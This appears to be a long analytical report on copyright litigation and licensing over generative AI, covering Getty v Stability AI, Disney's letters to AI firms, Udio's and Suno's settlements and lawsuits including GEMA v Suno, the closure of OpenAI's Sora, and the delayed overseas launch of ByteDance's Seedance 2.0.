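On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so a model that people download might count as one. But she held that a model that has never contained or stored the works is not a copy of them, so it cannot be an infringing copy. Getty won only a small part of its trademark claim, over early versions of Stable Diffusion that had sometimes put Getty's watermarks on pictures. In December the judge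 allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on copies.

One week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs. Much of the apparent conflict between the two decisions comes from differences in the evidence. ChatGPT had printed the lyrics in response to simple prompts, whereas Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs.

An image model can store almost none of its training pictures and still hold a recognisable version of a famous film frame that appeared on thousands of websites. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on roughly two billion pictures and fit into a file of about four gigabytes. That leaves an average of around two bytes per picture, far too little to store one, which supports the British view. But models memorise some pictures more than others. The AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist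 Reid Southen found in 2024 that Midjourney would produce near-copies of stills from *Avengers: Infinity War*, as Disney and Universal told the court.

If Smith's ruling survives, a company can train abroad, offer the model in Britain and deal with complaints about outputs by blocking prompts. Blocking prompts will no longer be enough if the appeal succeeds, and developers may have to get licences or leave the British market. Stable Diffusion remains available for now, and copies downloaded before the ruling would still work whatever the outcome of the appeal.

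### Why the letters worked faster

Character.AI and Google changed their products within weeks of receiving letters from Disney, while Midjourney had changed almost nothing after 16 months of litigation. This doesn't show that letters work better than lawsuits, because Disney also sent Midjourney a letter and sued when it had no effect. The companies that end up in court are mostly those willing to ignore a letter, so we would expect lawsuits to look slow even if each one added some pressure.

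The usual explanation for the quick changes is that a large platform loses little by blocking a few characters. This fits Google, since people use Gemini for many other things and few will cancel a subscription because it won't draw Elsa. Google also has a long business relationship with Disney, which is worth more than the pictures. The explanation fits Character.AI less well, because it is a start-up whose whole appeal is talking to characters. It gave in fastest, perhaps because its users could choose from a huge number of other characters.

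Midjourney is harder to explain this way. If its lawyers are right that the studios' characters appear in a tiny share of its pictures, a filter would have cost it little too, but it removed the one it had. The studios believe the characters attract subscribers. Midjourney's records of prompts and cancellations from the eight weeks of the video block could show who is right. The studios have also asked for its internal analysis of why it added and removed the protections.

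The kind of service also matters. US law shields websites from liability for what their users upload if they promptly remove infringing material after a complaint. Character.AI hosts chatbots that its users create, and YouTube hosts videos, so both had a legal incentive to act quickly and a routine for doing so. Consistent with this explanation, Google removed the YouTube videos before it blocked prompts. An image generator has a weaker claim to this legal protection because it makes the pictures itself, although Midjourney is trying to use it.

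Finally, a company that complies with a letter may avoid a lawsuit, but Midjourney can no longer avoid one. A filter would not have ended the training claim, and Warner Bros. Discovery presented Midjourney's earlier block as an admission. Midjourney still has a reason to filter, since ignoring complaints could raise the damages. But it would pay those damages only if it lost, while subscribers who want Batman are paying it now.

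## Music generators Udio and Suno

The two best-known music generators, Udio and Suno, settled with some of the record companies suing them while Midjourney was still fighting the film studios. Udio settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025 and immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they had made. Suno settled with Warner Music Group a month later. Suno still allows a limited number of downloads, and in September 2026 it replaced all its models with new ones that it says it trained on licensed music and user data.

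### MusicLM

Google was cautious about releasing a music generator before anyone had sued over one. On 26 January 2023, its researchers published a paper on MusicLM, a model that turned written descriptions into pieces of music several minutes long. They had trained it on 280,000 hours of recordings. They shared examples of its music but said they had no plans to release the model.

One of their concerns was memorisation. The researchers gave MusicLM short extracts from its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. Even after a ten-second extract, fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, though about 1% matched approximately. Ordinary users would presumably get copies less often, because they would not start with an extract from the training data. The paper still warned that the model might misappropriate creative work, and also raised concerns about cultural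 bias.

Google opened MusicLM to testers on 10 May 2023, 104 days after the paper, through its app for experiments, AI Test Kitchen. This version would not sing or imitate a named artist. As with OpenAI's later ban on singing in ChatGPT, no public letter or lawsuit prompted these limits. Since 104 days is quick for turning a research model into a public test, legal worries probably limited MusicLM's features more than they delayed its release.

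Other developers were less cautious. Suno released a test version of its music generator in July 2023, and former Google DeepMind researchers launched Udio in April 2024. Both services produced complete songs with vocals.

### Two lawsuits on one day

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony Music and Warner, sued both start-ups on 24 June 2024, Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, coordinated the cases. The labels mainly claimed that the start-ups had infringed copyright by training their models on the labels' recordings.

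A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and usually belongs to a songwriter or music publisher. The other covers the recording and usually belongs to a record company. US law allows people to imitate a recording, as the voice actors found, so a record company has a weak claim over a generated track, even one that sounds just like its recording. It has a stronger claim that the developer copied the recording for training.

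The labels used Udio's outputs as evidence of that copying. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop" produced a song with the same chords as The Temptations' "My Girl" and a very similar melody.

Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling on Anthropic's pirated books gave the labels a reason to look at how the start-ups had obtained the labels' recordings. In September they accused Udio of ripping the recordings from YouTube, and they have made nearly identical allegations against Suno. YouTube protects each media file with a "rolling cipher", which hides and frequently changes the file's address. Stream-ripping software works out the address and saves the file.

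US law forbids people to bypass a technical barrier that controls access to a work, and many courts do not accept fair use as a defence for doing so. Udio argued that anyone can watch a YouTube video, so YouTube's cipher controls only copying, and the law does not forbid bypassing that kind of barrier. The labels replied that a single barrier can control both access and copying, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the claim go ahead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026).

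The damages for bypassing a barrier are fairly low, at $200 to $2,500 per act. The claim is still valuable to the labels because they could win it even if the courts decide the training was fair use.

### Udio's walled garden

Universal and Udio announced their settlement on 29 October 2025, 16 months after the lawsuit began. Udio paid an undisclosed sum and took licences for Universal's recordings and compositions. The two companies promised a new subscription service in 2026, with a model that Universal said would be trained only on authorised and licensed music. Fans would be able to remix and combine songs if the artists agreed.

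Until then, Udio could keep its existing generator running only as a walled garden, with added filters and audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound. Udio immediately disabled downloads. Users complained on Reddit that it had betrayed them, and many said they would cancel their subscriptions. In early November, Udio reopened downloads for 48 hours so users could save their existing songs.

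The cause is unusually clear here because the settlement with Universal required Udio to disable downloads, and Udio did so on the day it announced the settlement. Downloads cost little to provide, so saving money does not explain the decision, and Udio would not have angered its paying customers without a reason. Udio may have been short of money, but that would explain only why it accepted Universal's terms.

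Universal probably could not have got the same result from a judge. If it had proved that the training was unlawful, it could have won damages and perhaps an order against using its recordings, but neither remedy has much to do with whether users may save original songs they generate.

The ban on downloads makes more sense as protection against competition. Streaming services generally pay rights holders according to their share of total listening, so every play of a generated song reduces everyone else's share. In a later complaint against Suno, the labels cited a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily new uploads in July 2026. Uploads are a poor measure of harm because many tracks attract hardly any listeners. But the worry is the market dilution that Judge Chhabria described, and a walled garden can largely prevent it by keeping Udio's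 songs off services like Spotify, however many its users generate.

The promised service apparently had not opened by early December 2026. In September, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) still described Universal as developing it with Udio. By then, Universal had also agreed to build a similar remix service with ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company. In July, Udio bought copy protection for its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Udio has not allowed downloads for more than 13 months, apart from the 48-hour window, and Universal and Udio have not promised to restore them in the new service.

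Udio's legal trouble also continued after the settlement. Warner settled on 19 November 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for 'next-generation' AI music platform*, but Sony did not. Sony sued Udio again in July 2026 after a judge refused to let it expand its original case. The new suit covers 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Paying for them at the roughly $3,100 per work that Anthropic paid authors would cost Udio about $93 million.

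By 18 December, Udio must also give Sony a sample of its users' prompts and the songs it made in response. The two sides have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The sample could show how often people ask for something close to an existing song. In the *New York Times* case, that kind of evidence favoured OpenAI.

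### Suno's licensed models

Suno was offering v3.5 when the labels sued, and it released v4, v4.5, v5 and v5.5 while the lawsuit went on. Contrary Research found that it still offered six models in May 2026, including v3.5.

When Suno settled with Warner in November 2025, it agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and to retire its existing ones. Warner said in a press release quoted by Music Business Worldwide that free users would no longer be able to download songs and that paying users would have a monthly cap, with the option to buy more downloads.

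The limits took effect on 3 September 2026. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) gives subscribers 20 or 60 downloads a month, depending on their plan. Free users get seven in total, which is slightly more generous than Warner's outline. The top tier has no limit on downloads from Suno Studio, its professional editing software. The caps also cover songs made before September. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* offered little beyond the option to cancel to customers who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads.

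Suno says the limits will make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. That may be true, but the settlement better explains them, because Warner had announced their outline more than nine months earlier. Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers could still export 40 million songs a month if each used only the lower allowance. The limits mostly restrict people who each upload hundreds of tracks in the hope of collecting royalties.

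Suno launched v6 on 9 September. In *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), its chief executive confirmed that Suno would retire all its earlier models. Users can still play and share existing songs, but they must use v6 to extend or remix them, so the results may sound different. Suno still refuses requests to imitate a known artist or song, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

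Retiring every model at once is much easier to explain as a promise to Warner than as a way to save money. Running six models at once costs money, so Suno might have dropped some of the older ones anyway, but software companies often keep an old version for customers who prefer it, as Suno itself had done.

Suno says it trained v6 from scratch. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the training data included licensed music and user data, but nothing from Universal or Sony (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). Warner chose which of its music to provide. Suno has also signed deals with the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, which owns TuneCore, a service independent musicians use to put songs on streaming platforms. Believe had blocked distribution of Suno-made songs in April, but under the new deal they can be eligible for release through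 Believe and TuneCore.

Outsiders can't easily check what went into v6 because Suno has not published which catalogues it used or how much music they contained (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Suno says that "user data" here means records of which songs users preferred. It makes two versions of each song and notes which one the user seems to like better. Its terms of service would also allow it to train on songs generated by its older models, which learned from unlicensed recordings.

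The labels dispute Suno's description and argue that the company found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Their argument would be stronger if v6 learned from songs that the older models generated than if it learned only from users' preferences, since little of the labels' recordings could have passed into it through preferences alone. Even if v6 did learn from generated songs, a court would still have to decide whether training on an imitation infringes the original.

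The licences have not satisfied every musician. Suno now shares revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner over its Suno deal and Universal over its Udio deal, alleging that the labels had neither paid nor informed musicians who played on the licensed recordings. The singer Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno on 1 September, accusing it of exploiting their names and likenesses. Another 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks, have since joined. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, the plaintiffs make no copyright claims and rely on the right of publicity and the Illinois biometric privacy law. A label's licence for its recordings would not necessarily settle those claims.

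### How good v6 is

Suno calls v6 its best generation of models. Independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its evaluators listen to two tracks that different models made from the same prompt, then choose the one they prefer before learning which model made which. Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains how it turns these votes into Elo scores, a type of rating that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, listeners should prefer a model that is *d* points ahead with probability

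$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, which covers songs with vocals, v6 came first with 1,144 points. The free v6-mini came second with 1,132, and the best model from another company, Mureka V9.5, had 1,102. v6's 42-point lead over Mureka V9.5 is larger than the margins of error but modest, implying that listeners would prefer v6 about 56% of the time.

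It is harder to tell whether v6 improved on Suno's v5.5, since the ranking does not include the older model. The two can be compared indirectly through Mureka V9, which also appears in Artificial Analysis' earlier *Instrumental Leaderboard*. There, v5.5 had 1,171 points and Mureka V9 had 1,177, practically a tie. In the vocal ranking, v6 is 81 points ahead of Mureka V9, enough to win about 61% of comparisons. That suggests an improvement, but only weakly, because Suno may be better at singing than at instrumentals. The earlier ranking also used votes from the public, whereas the newer one uses selected evaluators.

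At the least, Suno came first without using Universal's or Sony's recordings. Brody attributes this mostly to research and tuning, and says much of what improves a model is not its training data. But Suno's engineers had spent years learning what works by training models on unlicensed recordings. A company without that experience and with only Warner's catalogue might do worse.

The exchange was probably good for free users who only wanted to listen. In May they had v4.5-all, a free version from an older generation. They now have the model that came second, but they can keep only seven songs.

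### Universal and Sony sue again

Universal and Sony filed a second lawsuit against Suno on 18 September 2026, nine days after the launch of v6. It covers 60,202 recordings. Their original complaint had listed only 560 as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. The labels later got access to the training data and found many more of their recordings. On 18 August, Judge Dennis Saylor refused to let them add 61,026 works to the first case but suggested they could file another. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) describes the new complaint, which also accuses Suno of bypassing YouTube's cipher.

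The second lawsuit greatly increases the amount Suno could owe. For wilful infringement, the maximum is $84 million for the 560 recordings in the first suit and about $9 billion for the 60,202 in the second. The minimum for the second suit is about $45 million. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June.

These totals could be much lower. If a court counts each album as one work, and each album has about ten of the disputed tracks, the maximum drops to roughly $900 million. At the price Anthropic paid per book, the 60,202 recordings would cost about $187 million. Suno could plausibly pay that, since its annualised revenue had passed $300 million by February.

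In its 20 October answer to the labels' second suit, Suno again admitted using YT-DLP, a free downloading program, to take training audio from YouTube, and pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). It also accused the labels of copyright misuse, the defence that failed for Ross Intelligence. Ten days later it asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first, where the labels are also arguing market dilution.

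That ruling is a long way off. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Saylor has set a deadline of 22 June 2027, nearly three years after the first complaint, for dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide claims without a trial. Saylor will then need time to decide, and the losing side can appeal.

By then Suno will have stopped offering every model that the first case was about. An order to destroy those models would have little effect on users, so the labels will rely mainly on claims for money in that case. This gives Universal and Sony a good reason to argue that v6 has the same problem as its predecessors. If they are right, a judge could restrict the model that people use.

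Other rights holders are suing. The publisher Round Hill Music sued in August for damages that it says could reach $1 billion or more, and it has said it does not intend to settle. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada, which license music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, have also sued.

### GEMA v. Suno

Suno has so far lost only in Germany. GEMA, the collecting society that also won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics, sued Suno in Munich on 21 January 2025. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Suno had ignored repeated requests to take a licence. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026.

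The case concerned six compositions: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Because GEMA administers rights in compositions, it could claim that Suno's outputs were infringing, which is very hard for record companies to do. Its staff and lawyers gave Suno's v3.5 and v4 the original lyrics, a title and a style of music, with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The models produced tunes that the judges recognised as the originals.

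PPC Land reports that GEMA needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four songs.

Suno argued that GEMA had deliberately prompted the model to produce copies and was responsible for the results. The judges disagreed because the prompts were simple and the model supplied the melody. As in the OpenAI case, they also inferred from the outputs that the model contained copies of the songs, which Suno had admitted training on.

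The 176 attempts are better evidence of memorisation than of ordinary use. Lyrics restrict the rhythm of a melody, and pop songs share many chords, so a few resemblances in 176 attempts might be luck. A close match to the whole tune is much less likely to be luck, especially within four attempts. But an ordinary user who wants to hear "Atemlos durch die Nacht" will not generate 176 versions when the original is on YouTube. The judges accepted a version of this argument and rejected one of GEMA's claims, that Suno had made the songs available to people on demand.

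Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* lists four things that the court ordered Suno to stop doing with the six works:

1. Copying them to train its models, including in the United States.
2. Storing them inside its models.
3. Offering in Germany a model trained on them.
4. Creating infringing adaptations of them through its outputs.

Each future breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, alternatively, up to six months' detention. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringement since July 2023 and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. These two orders cover only three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth. The court also authorised GEMA to announce the result, once the judgment is final, in a quarter-page notice in the national newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

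The first order is the most unusual, because Suno trained its models in the United States. The judges relied on a German law that lets collecting societies, but not record labels or publishers, bring related foreign infringements before one court. They then applied the four American fair use factors and found for GEMA on all of them. They distinguished the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown outputs that closely resembled their books.

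American judges do not have to follow this reading of their law, and they would probably be reluctant to enforce a German ban on training in Massachusetts. The orders about Germany therefore give GEMA more practical leverage, because Suno has paying customers there and keeps copies of its models on servers there.

The judgment is not final, and Suno can appeal. GEMA could enforce the four bans in the meantime by putting up €150,000 as security for each, a modest sum for an organisation with more than 100,000 members. The security would compensate Suno if the judgment were overturned.

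There is no clear sign that Suno's service in Germany changed because of the ruling. Lawyers' commentaries on the ruling do not mention a withdrawal or a German block, and Music Business Worldwide described the launch of v6 in September as global. With that launch, 40 days after the ruling, Suno retired v3.5 and v4 everywhere, including Germany. But eight months before the ruling, Suno had already promised Warner that it would retire them, so the change owes little to GEMA's case.

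The ruling may have made Suno more eager to obtain licences. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that Suno announced its deal with BMG, a German company, within two weeks of the judgment. But the companies may well have been negotiating long before then.

Replacing the models may not solve Suno's problem in Germany. A licence from a record company may cover only the recording, while GEMA administers rights in the composition. Alphaville's "Forever Young", for example, came out on a Warner label, so Warner could in principle let Suno train on the recording while GEMA still objected to the use of the song. If v6 can also reproduce the six compositions, GEMA could try to have Suno fined or bring a new case. Repeating GEMA's prompts on v6 would test whether it can.

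### Why Udio gave up more than Suno

The strength of the labels' claims does not explain why Udio lost downloads and Suno kept them. The same companies sued both start-ups on the same day over the same kind of training, and they accuse both of ripping recordings from YouTube. The first settlement came after 16 months for Udio and 17 for Suno.

Part of the explanation is which label settled first with each company. Universal, which has championed the walled garden, insisted on one for Udio, while Warner accepted a cap on downloads from Suno. Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens", and Universal is still suing Suno. Universal may therefore have offered Suno the same terms and been refused.

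Suno could also better afford to refuse. WBUR (2026) put its value at $2.45 billion in February, and that more than doubled by June. Its investors seem to have treated the lawsuits as a normal business expense. Udio was smaller and had announced only $10 million of funding at its launch. A start-up in that position has to worry about legal bills and nervous investors long before a verdict, as Ross did.

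Suno also had more to lose than Udio by ending downloads. Many of its subscribers pay because they want to use their songs elsewhere, and when Udio stopped allowing this in October 2025, customers left. Suno had seen them leave, and had presumably gained some of them, by the time it settled with Warner weeks later. A restriction at one company does little to keep generated songs off streaming services while a larger rival still offers downloads.

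If Universal eventually settles with Suno and lets it keep offering downloads, Suno's size and money probably mattered more than Universal's principles. If Suno also has to block downloads, Udio may have been the first to meet a condition that Universal sets for everyone.

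## Video generators Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

Udio and Suno had to restrict their products to get licences from record companies. Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI for the video generator Sora 2 without asking for a cash fee, but OpenAI closed Sora 2 before they had finalised the deal. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had no licence from the Hollywood studios for its video generator, Seedance 2.0. The studios threatened ByteDance with legal action in February 2026, and by April it was offering Seedance 2.0 to Americans.

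### Characters in Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video together with matching speech and sound effects, according to the company's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Most people used it through a new app, also called Sora, which showed a feed of other users' videos. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

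At first OpenAI let users generate fictional characters unless the owner had opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes user-made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, including one in which SpongeBob gives a speech as a dictator. The animation news site Cartoon Brew reports that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and that legal experts expected copyright suits if OpenAI kept the policy.

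Those experts had a good argument. A US copyright owner doesn't have to object in advance to keep its rights, so a studio that ignored OpenAI's opt-out could still sue over every video of its characters. Europe's opt-out exception does not protect outputs, so it would not have helped OpenAI either. Some of the videos, perhaps including the SpongeBob speech, were probably lawful parodies, but OpenAI could hardly have checked each one.

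On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders "more granular control" over characters, similar to the opt-in rule that Sora already used for people's likenesses. Owners would be able to set conditions on how users depicted their characters, or forbid it. He also promised to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used.

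Altman wrote in the post that the change would come "soon", but he did not make clear what would happen to a character whose owner had not contacted OpenAI. Sora would not generate the character under a true opt-in rule, but would continue to do so under an opt-out rule with finer settings. Big studios have lawyers who will fill in the form either way, so the default matters most to illustrators and small publishers, who may not know that Sora can generate their characters.

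Legal pressure best explains the change, even though lawsuits had only been predicted when it came. OpenAI restricted what rights holders were complaining about while the app was popular and the characters were part of its appeal. Altman described many rights holders as "very excited" about this new kind of fan fiction, which is hard to reconcile with agencies telling their clients to opt out.

OpenAI may also have expected to back down. Altman wrote that the company had discussed the issue at length before the launch, so the complaints cannot have surprised it. A new app needs attention most in its first few days, and during those days Sora could generate videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu.

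### Real people, living and dead

Sora treated real people differently from the start. It would not depict a recognisable public figure without consent, and users who put themselves into videos could control who else used their likeness. OpenAI set these rules before anyone could complain about the app, presumably with the Scarlett Johansson dispute in mind. Fake videos of real people also raise problems of fraud and disinformation, regardless of who owns the rights.

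The rule worked less well for dead people. Users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down only after the families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

An estate's legal position depends on where it is, because only some US states let heirs control a dead person's likeness. Embarrassment over the videos mocking King probably mattered to OpenAI at least as much as the law, since they would have been bad for the company even in a state where his heirs had no claim. For users, the removal of King was the second restriction in the app's short life, and there was no obvious substitute for him in these videos.

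### The Disney licence

In December 2025, about ten weeks after Altman's post, Disney and OpenAI announced a partnership. Disney would take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters, including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, for Sora videos.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licence fee. Disney's reward therefore depended on OpenAI's overall value and hardly at all on demand for Mickey Mouse videos. Keeping the licence would have cost OpenAI no cash.

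The deal made sense only because of the earlier restriction. OpenAI had little reason to pay for characters while Sora generated them by default. Once OpenAI had promised to ask rights holders first, Disney could sell it a licence that would restore part of what users had lost.

The companies never finalised the deal and no money changed hands, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026). Even a completed deal would have restored only some of the characters from Sora's first days, since SpongeBob and Pikachu belong to other companies.

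### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, 175 days after the launch. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the API, which other companies used to build Sora into their products, was due to close on 24 September. OpenAI also dropped the idea of video generation inside ChatGPT.

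The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the Sora app cost around $1 million a day while its users fell from about a million to about 500,000. At the lower number, that is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, far more than most people would pay for an app of funny clips. The figure is plausible. ByteDance charges Chinese companies about $2 for 15 seconds of Seedance 2.0 video, so one such clip per user per day would cost about the same.

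In the same post in which he offered control to rights holders, Altman wrote that people were generating many more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money" from the videos.

People also lost interest, and downloads had fallen 45% by January. A growing app might be worth running at a loss, as ChatGPT was for a long time, but Sora was shrinking.

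OpenAI also wanted its computing power for other work. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, had told staff the week before that it was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. On the day it announced the closure, OpenAI also retreated from handling purchases in its shopping service, a decision unrelated to film characters. The Journal blamed competition, particularly from Anthropic, and found that OpenAI had cancelled training runs for new video models. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman's later remarks that the company needed to concentrate its computing power on automated researchers.

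Boing Boing goes a bit too far in ruling out "copyright chaos" altogether. The Journal listed copyright problems among Sora's troubles, along with a fear that low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's brand. Nobody outside the company knows how much the copyright problems contributed to the decision, but several facts suggest that it was not much.

OpenAI had already chosen a less drastic way to deal with complaints about characters, using an opt-in rule and a filter. These measures address claims about outputs while leaving users free to make other videos, such as ones of their dogs. Closing the whole service prevented users from making those videos too, and it does nothing about claims over training.

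The timing also fits badly with the idea that OpenAI closed Sora to appease rights holders. They were angriest in October, and by March Disney, the most litigious of the studios, had become a partner. No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day*, which also draws on the Journal's investigation, reports that Disney got only hours' notice of the closure. If OpenAI had been giving in to Hollywood, it would presumably have told Disney sooner. OpenAI also planned to leave the API running for another six months, whereas it had removed the Sky voice four days after talks with Johansson's team began.

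The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that xAI and Google pressed ahead with video while OpenAI was cutting projects that used a lot of server capacity. Both companies face the same copyright law as OpenAI, and Google had received a letter from Disney. They had more computing power to spare for video, or valued video more.

OpenAI's decision to close Sora reportedly ended the Disney deal, though some accounts give the deal's collapse as a reason for the closure. Michael Traube, an entertainment lawyer quoted by Hughes Hubbard, thought it unclear whether the two sides had fallen out while negotiating terms. If they had, rights holders would deserve more credit for the closure, but Disney's surprise at the decision makes a falling-out less likely.

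The argument for an indirect effect is better. Characters were a large part of the early fun, so the October restrictions may have driven some users away and made the app harder to justify. Weekly usage figures from before and after the filters tightened would help to test this. But apps built on novelty often lose users anyway, and OpenAI had a way to bring back 200 popular characters. It closed Sora without waiting to see whether the characters would bring users back, so it evidently didn't expect them to make video profitable.

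Rights holders can take credit for the limits on what Sora could generate from October onwards, but OpenAI would probably have closed Sora at around the same time even if no studio had complained.

Sora may return in another form. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing a deal with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up's founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research head Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. Such a deal would suit a company that wanted someone else to pay for the servers, but it might also transfer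 some of the legal risk, so it doesn't clearly favour either of the two explanations.

### The letters about Seedance 2.0

ByteDance announced Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. The day before, the film-maker Ruairi Robinson had posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he said he made with a two-line prompt. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reports that the clip alarmed Hollywood.

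The studios reacted much faster than they had to Midjourney. Charles Rivkin, head of the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, accused ByteDance of using American works on "a massive scale" in a single day, as Mann (2026) reported in *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* on 13 February. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the same day, which IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, calls the first formal step in the dispute.

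By 16 February ByteDance had promised to "strengthen current safeguards", according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures then sent letters of their own, and on 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* reports that the association wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list in writing what it had done. The letter called the infringement a "feature, not a bug", according to Davies's *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*.

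In its letter, Disney accused ByteDance of using its characters to train Seedance and of letting users generate them, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. TechNode also reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance had paused the model's global launch because of the disputes. ByteDance had reportedly planned that launch for mid-March.

After a short pause, ByteDance released the model abroad through CapCut, its video-editing app, starting with paying users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. These seven countries had it by 25 March, when the release expanded to more countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). Parts of Europe followed on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April.

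| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the Chinese launch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Launch in China | 0 |
| 13 February | Disney's letter | 1 |
| 20 February | Motion Picture Association's letter | 8 |
| Mid-March | Planned launch abroad, shelved | about 31 |
| By 25 March | Release to CapCut users in seven countries | at most 41 |
| 7 April | Release to CapCut users in the United States begins | 54 |
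| 9 April | Sale to businesses through the reseller fal | 56 |
| 14 April | ByteDance's cloud arm fully opens its API | 61 |
| 31 July | Launch of Seedance 2.5 | 169 |
| 17 August | Memorandum with the association | 186 |

Accounts differ by a day or two on some dates. CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* dates the foreign release from CapCut's post on Thursday 26 March, which makes the lag 42 days. CapCut warned Americans that the model might take some time to reach everyone, so many probably got it after 7 April.

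### How much of the delay the letters caused

Seedance 2.0 is a useful example for deployment lag because ByteDance had a product that worked, a first market and a planned date for the others. Taking 15 March as the planned date, the lag in days splits into a part that was already in the plan and a part that came after it:

$$L_{\text{abroad}} = 41 = 31 + 10$$

$$L_{\text{US}} = 54 = 31 + 23$$

On these figures, the studios delayed the model by about ten days in the first foreign countries, and by about three weeks in the United States if the planned launch included Americans. They therefore account for only part of the six-week gap between its release in China and in the rest of the world.

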